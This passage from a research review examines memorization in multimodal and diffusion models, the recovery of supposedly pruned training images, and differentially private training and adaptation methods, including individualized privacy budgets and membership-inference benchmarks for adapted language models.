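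To see what affects the score, they shuffled the captions of 500 out of 5,000 pairs. The wrongly captioned pairs averaged 0.586, and the others 0.440. They also concluded that the text encoder memorizes more than the image encoder, with scores of 0.209 and 0.168 on the older SSLMem measure. But a later passage in the paper gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score, so that conclusion needs checking.

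In these experiments, less memorization went with better performance. Rotating among five captions per image, instead of always using one, lowered the average memorization score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.1 to 64.9 percent. Adding a little random noise to the text representations during training also reduced memorization and improved accuracy.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why models memorize training data. When they deleted up to 100 of the most memorized image-caption pairs from the COCO dataset and retrained, accuracy rose sharply. The advantage shrank as they deleted more, and somewhere between 400 and 800 deletions, removing memorized pairs became worse than removing random ones. They argue that the first deletions mostly removed bad captions, which had taught the model nothing useful, while later ones removed rare but correct examples.

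Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, extended the score to any number of data types by comparing every pair. In a model trained on sound, video and text, the most memorized examples were those whose sound, video and text were largely unrelated. To reduce memorization in AudioCLIP, which combines sound, images and text, they picked the 5 percent of examples with the highest scores partway through training and added noise to their representations from then on. This worked best when they started about four fifths of the way through training.

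To check that the noise was not helping in general, they added the same amount to other groups of examples. Retrieval accuracy in the table is how often the model, given a sound and an image, placed the right text among its top five results.

| Examples that received noise | Retrieval accuracy | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 0.332 |
| Random | 37.2% | 0.329 |
| Least memorized | 36.1% | 0.338 |
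| Largest training error | 39.9% | 0.280 |
| Most memorized | 43.3% | 0.262 |

These results rule out a universal trade-off between memorization and performance, since a model can improve by forgetting errors. They are less encouraging for privacy, because a patient with a rare disease supplies data that is both unusual and correct, and removing such data harmed performance. Boenisch's inference is most plausible for people like this patient, though nobody has shown that the harm is unavoidable even for them. Most of the measured memorization also remained after the best remedy.

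### Finding NeMo: a few neurons

Diffusion models pose a more direct risk because they can output a training image almost pixel for pixel. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by an embedding, a numerical version of the user's prompt. Different starting noise should produce different pictures, but when the prompt is the caption of a memorized image, the model produces the same picture every time.

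Earlier researchers traced memorization to very specific captions, small datasets and uninformative guiding signals, according to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026). Repeated images in the training data also contribute.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024), which Boenisch and Dziedzic co-authored, looked for the neurons responsible for memorization in Stable Diffusion v1.4. It searched the layers through which the prompt guides the image, using 500 captions that other researchers had linked to memorized images.

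Their method first switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorized caption, then switches off more until the model's first denoising steps no longer look similar across different starting noises. It then switches the neurons back on, first layer by layer and then one at a time, and keeps on its list only those that bring the copying back.

For images that the model copied exactly, the method needed a median of four neurons. For 28 captions, one neuron was enough. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17 percent of the exactly copied images. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 0.80. Overall image quality barely changed, even with 750 neurons switched off.

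Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that single neurons can be responsible for memorizing particular images, and that developers could remove the problem permanently without retraining. But they also noted that these neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out. This caveat fits poorly with their conclusion because, if it is right, the image could remain in the network after its trigger is gone.

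### Finding DoRI: the images were still there

A year later, the same five authors and Antoni Kowalczuk examined whether some other input could still bring the images back (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025, *Finding DoRI*). They tested NeMo and a rival method, Wanda, which removes individual weights instead of whole neurons.

Their test leaves the pruned model unchanged and searches for a new embedding. It starts with the embedding of the original caption, adds noise to the memorized image, and has the model predict that noise. It then adjusts the embedding slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this 50 times with fresh noise. The model then generates ten pictures from the new embedding. The memorized image counts as retained if at least one of these pictures scores above 0.7 for similarity to it.

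| Model and pruning method | Images copied from the original caption | Images copied from the new embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The search uses the target image, so it might encode that image in the embedding. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on images the model had not memorized. After 50 steps it recovered at most 2 percent of them, and reliably forcing the model to produce an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. The pruned models must therefore have retained the memorized images.

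This refutes the claim that switching off a few neurons removes an image. It also weakens Boenisch's claim in her essay that the method is a practical solution for already trained models. The neurons do matter for the original caption, so pruning still offers some protection against ordinary prompts, but anyone who can download the model can supply an embedding directly.

The paper goes further and argues that memorization is not local at all. It offers three kinds of evidence:

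- **Inputs.** From 100 random starting points, the search found 100 widely scattered embeddings that all reproduced the same image.
- **Activity.** These embeddings produced patterns of activity in the network that differed about as much as those for captions of different images.
- **Weights.** The pruning methods selected different weights depending on which embedding they analysed, even though the image was the same.

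This is good evidence that many routes lead to one image, but weaker evidence about where the image is stored, since many routes could lead to an image stored in one place. The researchers concentrated on the layers that pruning methods target, and they acknowledge that other components might show signs of locality. The October 2025 version of *Finding Dori* was subtitled "Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Not Local". The version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML has a more neutral subtitle, "Discovery of Retained Images in Diffusion Models".

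### Retraining the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose adjusting all of the model's weights. Their procedure repeatedly searches for embeddings that reproduce a memorized image, then trains the model to generate similar images that are not copies from those embeddings. A pruned model is good enough to make these substitute images for training. Including ordinary captioned images in the same training runs preserves the model's general ability.

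After five passes, the search recovered only 2 percent of the memorized images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 6 percent from v2.0. Image quality improved slightly on a standard measure, and further training on other images did not bring the deleted ones back. The best existing method for deleting particular images left 39 percent recoverable in v1.4. Training only a small add-on to the network failed. Stronger pruning with Wanda removed the images but badly damaged the pictures the model generated.

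The remedy needs more computing power than pruning, and developers must first know which images the model has memorized. Researchers have compiled a list for Stable Diffusion v1.4, but most models have no public list. The method does not protect people whose photographs are not on such a list.

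## How well can differential privacy protect each person's data?

Differential privacy (DP) works during training, so it also protects people whose data the model has memorized without anyone knowing. Much of Boenisch's research concerns who should set the privacy budget ε, and for whom.

### Two ways to train with differential privacy

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats four steps:

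1. Pick each training example for the current batch with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Shorten, or "clip", any gradient longer than a limit c to length c.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × c, and update the model with the result.

With c = 1, the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Even a very unusual example can move the sum by at most 1, and noise a few times that size hides whether the example was included. The privacy loss grows with the number of steps and with (q/σ)², so engineers can reduce it by using each example less often or adding more noise.

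PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, adds the noise at a different point. Developers split the private data into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for public, unlabelled data, and the developers add noise to the vote counts before picking the winning label. A "student" model learns from the public data and these labels, and the developers release only the student. Each person's record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per label. Every label uses up some of the privacy budget, and labelling stops when the budget runs out.

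### Individual budgets

Both methods normally apply one ε to the whole dataset. If one patient insists on ε = 1, a hospital must add enough noise for ε = 1 even if every other patient would accept ε = 3.

Individualized privacy keeps the differential privacy formula but uses the ε of the person whose data is added or removed. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022), which Boenisch co-authored, describes two ways to do this. Upsampling copies a record to several teachers if its owner accepts weaker protection. The weighting method groups people by privacy budget and counts some teachers' votes more than others.

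They took their budget groups from earlier research on attitudes to privacy: 34 percent of people with ε = 1, 43 percent with ε = 2 and 23 percent with ε = 3. On MNIST's handwritten digits, standard PATE produced 365 labels before the budget ran out, while upsampling produced 1,333 and weighting 1,312. Accuracy per label was almost the same. Oddly, when 54 percent of people wanted the strongest protection, weighting produced more labels, 1,894, although there was less budget to use.

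Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, brought the idea to DP-SGD. Their Sample method varies how often training uses an example, and their Scale method varies how much the example may contribute. For CIFAR10 photographs and the same three groups, they calculated these settings:

| Setting | Standard DP-SGD | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample: probability of use in each step | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
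| Scale: clipping limit | 0.4 | 0.244 | 0.430 | 0.574 |

Under Sample, the average sampling probability q stays at about 0.02, so batches keep their size, while the noise multiplier σ falls from 3.29 to 1.97. The strictest group loses no protection, because its ratio q/σ is 0.012/1.97, or 0.0061, the same as 0.020/3.29 under standard DP-SGD.

Scale adds the same noise to everyone's gradients, with a standard deviation of about 0.80 by the paper's formula. That is 3.29 times the strictest group's limit of 0.244, which is the ratio needed for ε = 1, but only 1.4 times the most relaxed group's limit.

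Less noise made the models more accurate:

| Dataset | One budget, ε = 1 | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Part of the gain on SVHN and CIFAR10 may come from tuning. Boenisch and colleagues tuned the new methods separately, and on CIFAR10 they trained them for 60 or 70 passes over the data, compared with 30 for the standard method. In four other tests that reused the settings tuned for standard DP-SGD, the gains ranged from 0.2 points for a BERT language model to 5.1 points for a network that classifies surnames.

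The budgets also measurably affected protection. In a membership inference test of Sample, the attack's AUC was 0.537 for examples with ε = 10 and 0.581 for those with ε = 20.

### Objections to individual budgets

**A person's privacy budget can itself be sensitive.** If cancer patients tend to choose strong protection, anyone who learns a person's budget can guess at the diagnosis. Boenisch and colleagues, who raised this problem, reply that only the party that trains the model needs to know the budgets, and it already holds the data. An outsider would have to infer them from the model. Their test of this took more than 1,500 models and showed only a difference between whole groups, whose scores overlapped too much to tell with certainty which group any one person belonged to.

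That reply depends on how hard attacks are to run, and they can become easier. Boenisch later helped develop an audit that uses natural identifiers and needs no extra models, although it tests random strings rather than personal records. The differential privacy guarantee for the data does not by itself keep the privacy budget secret.

People may also choose badly. Mühl and colleagues suggest that individuals pick a level such as "high" or "low", while a regulator or ethics committee sets the ε value for each level so that even the lowest protects people in practice. This largely addresses the concern that users cannot interpret ε, but it takes part of the choice away from them.

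**Cautious groups may get a worse model.** In most of their experiments, Boenisch and colleagues assigned privacy budgets to images at random. In practice, people's choices may depend on what their data contains. For example, people with a stigmatized disease may want more protection. *INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model may then learn less about them, even if every group is the same size.

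Their argument compares the directions in which two groups' data would push the model. Let group 1 be the stricter, with sampling probability q₁, clipping limit C₁ and n₁ examples. Training is certain to reduce both groups' errors in a given step only if

1 + cos(angle) × (q₂ n₂ C₂)/(q₁ n₁ C₁)

exceeds a positive number that depends on the problem. With the CIFAR10 probabilities above and groups of equal size, the fraction is 0.031/0.012, or about 2.6. The expression turns negative once the angle passes about 113 degrees, and the stricter group's error may then rise while the other group's falls.

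Tian and colleagues propose sorting each batch by error and giving less weight to the examples the model already handles well, while still respecting every privacy budget. This raised accuracy for owners with stronger privacy protection by about ten points in some tests, and overall accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. However, recall for owners with weaker protection fell moderately on CIFAR data.

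**One person's risk can depend on other people's choices.** This objection applies mainly to Sample. Its average sampling probability is fixed, so when some people choose strong privacy, training must use other people's data more often. Everyone still gets their promised ε, at the agreed small failure probability δ. But (ε, δ) is only one point on the curve that describes the whole risk, and two training runs that share that point can carry different risks elsewhere on the curve.

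In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) calculated that for a person with ε = 8, the attacker's advantage (the largest gap between the rates of correct and false alarms) ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on everyone else's budgets. They then simulated a dishonest trainer who gives one target ε = 32 and lowers everyone else's budget to 4. On records of credit card defaults, this made 62 percent of the targets easier to identify, even though each person's formal privacy guarantee still held.

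It is less certain how large the effect is in ordinary use. Kaiser and colleagues set δ to 10⁻¹², partly to make the effect easier to measure, and one of their MNIST tests found nothing significant. They also argue that contributors could collude to expose a victim, but they tested only the case where the trainer controls the budgets. Collusion would matter most in federated learning, where a few hospitals might hold all the data. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) already extends individual budgets to that setting.

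Boenisch and colleagues' paper predates both 2026 critiques, so it addresses them only indirectly. It contains an early sign of the dependence. Examples with ε = 10 were safer when the model was also trained on examples with ε = 20 than when every example had ε = 10. The paper presents this as a benefit, but other people's data can also make a person's data less safe.

One remedy is to use Scale, because its risk curve does not depend on other people's budgets. Kaiser and colleagues measured an effect about a tenth as large with Scale, and its accuracy in the 2023 tests was never more than about 0.3 points below Sample's. They also propose adding a third number to each person's guarantee to cap how far the actual risk may depart from that of standard DP. Neither remedy helps with the problem Tian and colleagues describe, which also affects Scale.

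### Private prompts and open language models

Training a large language model from scratch with DP is expensive, so most research protects only the adaptation data. A company can also adapt a model without changing it, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Duan, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues showed that these examples leak. They identified the example in a GPT-3 model's prompt, with an average AUC of 0.84, by checking how confidently the model gave the right answer.

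They offered two defences. PromptDPSGD applies DP-SGD to a "soft" prompt, a short list of trainable numbers placed before the input. PromptPATE gives each teacher a prompt with different private examples, has the teachers vote on labels for public texts, and uses the labelled texts as examples in a new prompt. On film reviews, PromptPATE reached 92.7 percent accuracy at ε = 0.147, compared with 95.2 percent without privacy protection.

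PromptPATE protects the examples from customers who query the model, but not from the model's provider, who sees every teacher's prompt. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this problem in comparing open and closed models. All four methods it examined for closed models revealed customers' queries to the provider, and three also revealed much of the training data. The fourth needed a capable open model running locally, which the company could have adapted and used instead.

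Open models were also more accurate and cost less. At ε = 8, Llama 3 8B reached 96.0 percent accuracy on film reviews with a private version of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. GPT-4 Turbo reached 95.9 percent with a method for closed models. Including 10,000 queries, Llama cost about $28 and GPT-4 Turbo about $138. On dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo cost $3,419 and scored 33.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, while the much smaller BART-Large scored 39.1 for less than $5.

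These models and prices are now out of date, and not every comparison used equal privacy budgets. Claude 2.1, the best closed model on average, was tested at ε below 0.3, although Hanke and colleagues found that a larger budget hardly helped the method used with it. Their privacy finding still applies, because a provider that runs the model receives the queries unless it can compute on encrypted text. This finding also supports Boenisch's preference for open models.

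### How much do privately adapted models leak?

A hospital cannot tell from a theoretical privacy guarantee how well a real attack would work. Marek, Rossi and colleagues, including Boenisch and Dziedzic, measured this in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR.

They needed models with public pretraining data, so they chose five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, two GPT-Neo models, and two OLMo models. The main results come from Pythia 1B. Its pretraining collection, the Pile, let them choose adaptation data at different distances from what the model had already seen:

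- **Identical:** books from the Pile itself.
- **Similar:** unseen books, computer code and Enron emails from the Pile's validation set.
- **Different:** chat dialogues from the SAMSum dataset and German Wikipedia articles.

They adapted the model in four ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters, and head fine-tuning changes only the last layer. LoRA trains about 1 million added parameters, and prefix tuning trains extra numbers that go into every layer. They compared ε = 0.1, ε = 8 and no differential privacy.

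Their main attack, RMIA, is a form of membership inference. In the strongest version they test, the attacker adapts a second copy of the same base model on similar data and compares the two models. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Adaptation method | Identical or similar data, ε = 8 | Different data, ε = 8 | Identical or similar data, ε = 0.1 | Different data, ε = 0.1 |
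|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Head fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Without DP, the attack was nearly perfect, averaging 1.00 and 0.98. DP therefore helped a great deal, but at ε = 8, a common choice in research, much of the adaptation data was still easy to identify.

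Marek and colleagues conclude that data close to the pretraining data leaks more. This holds on average at ε = 8, but the gap is small and comes mainly from prefix tuning. With head fine-tuning, closer data leaked less. It is clearer that exact overlap made almost no difference. At ε = 8, books from the pretraining set averaged 0.76 and unseen books 0.77, so developers cannot make adaptation safe just by removing data that also appears in the pretraining set.

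The attacker's resources mattered more. An attacker who had only the public base model for comparison averaged 0.55 on identical or similar data at ε = 8, and 0.51 on different data. Strong attacks are still realistic when a company adapts a public model, since anyone with similar data can download the same model and adapt a copy.

The study also tested extraction by planting secret strings in the adaptation data. Prefix tuning was the most vulnerable to extraction, while LoRA and head fine-tuning resisted it. At ε = 0.1, the strings were about as exposed as they would be to random guessing. LoRA generally gave the best balance. On computer code, at equal prediction quality, its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.83 for full fine-tuning.

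Private adaptation did little to protect the pretraining data. After most adaptations, the model could still reproduce more than 460 memorized passages in the test. Prefix tuning at ε = 0.1 reduced the number to about 430.

### Why the theorem still holds

When a pretrained model is adapted with DP, the guarantee covers only what the adaptation adds, not everything the model might leak. It compares two versions of the same pretrained model, one adapted with a person's record and one without it. Both versions contain whatever the model learned about that person in pretraining, so DP does not protect that information. If someone's email was in both the pretraining and adaptation data, DP limits only what the model learns from it during adaptation.

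Nor does an AUC of 0.78 at ε = 8 break the promise about the adaptation data. Ranking a member above a non-member means telling apart two datasets that differ by one removal and one addition, which costs at most 2ε. If members and non-members are a random split of the same data, the average AUC can therefore reach

e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

apart from a small allowance for δ. At ε = 8 this is almost exactly 1, so how much leaks in practice depends on the data, the adaptation method and the attacker.

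The results at ε = 0.1 are harder to explain. The ceiling on AUC there is about 0.55, yet the attack on full fine-tuning reached 0.80 on computer code. Pretraining cannot explain this, because the code came from the validation set. The result may reflect chance, a difference between the member and non-member texts, choosing the best attack settings after seeing the results, or an error in the private training. Real leakage is also an unlikely explanation because the AUC for full fine-tuning on code was slightly lower at ε = 8, where protection is weaker, and the attack using only the base model scored 0.52. The benchmark is good evidence that ε = 8 can be too weak, but it does not reliably show how much leaks at ε = 0.1.

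### Privacy4FMs

Boenisch's European Research Council project, Privacy4FMs, aims to close the gap between the two training stages. She told Theobald that her approach provides "a theoretical privacy guarantee across the entire lifecycle of foundation models", without the large losses in quality that earlier private pretraining caused. The project's EU record on CORDIS, *Privacy preservation throughout foundational model training*, describes this guarantee as one the project will establish.

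The plan extends individualized privacy beyond the earlier papers, in which people's preferences set the budgets. According to CISPA, the project starts from the idea that data points need different levels of protection because pretraining and adaptation data depend on each other in complex ways. This suits pretraining better, since developers who collect billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned on them to choose a budget. They would have to work out who needs more protection, and the benchmark suggests that similarity between the two datasets is at best a rough guide.

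Boenisch also wants audits that translate an attack's success rate into privacy risks under the GDPR. Anonymeter, which she helped develop, already does something similar for synthetic data.

The ICLR benchmark, whose acknowledgements list the grant, is an early published result. Besides reporting measurements, it defines four kinds of audit: of pretraining, of adaptation, of both together, and of how adaptation affects leakage of pretraining data. In the joint audit, the attacker receives the model from before and after adaptation and tries to determine whether a record was in one dataset, both or neither. A joint guarantee would have to withstand this attack, but the benchmark does not provide one or the link to the GDPR.
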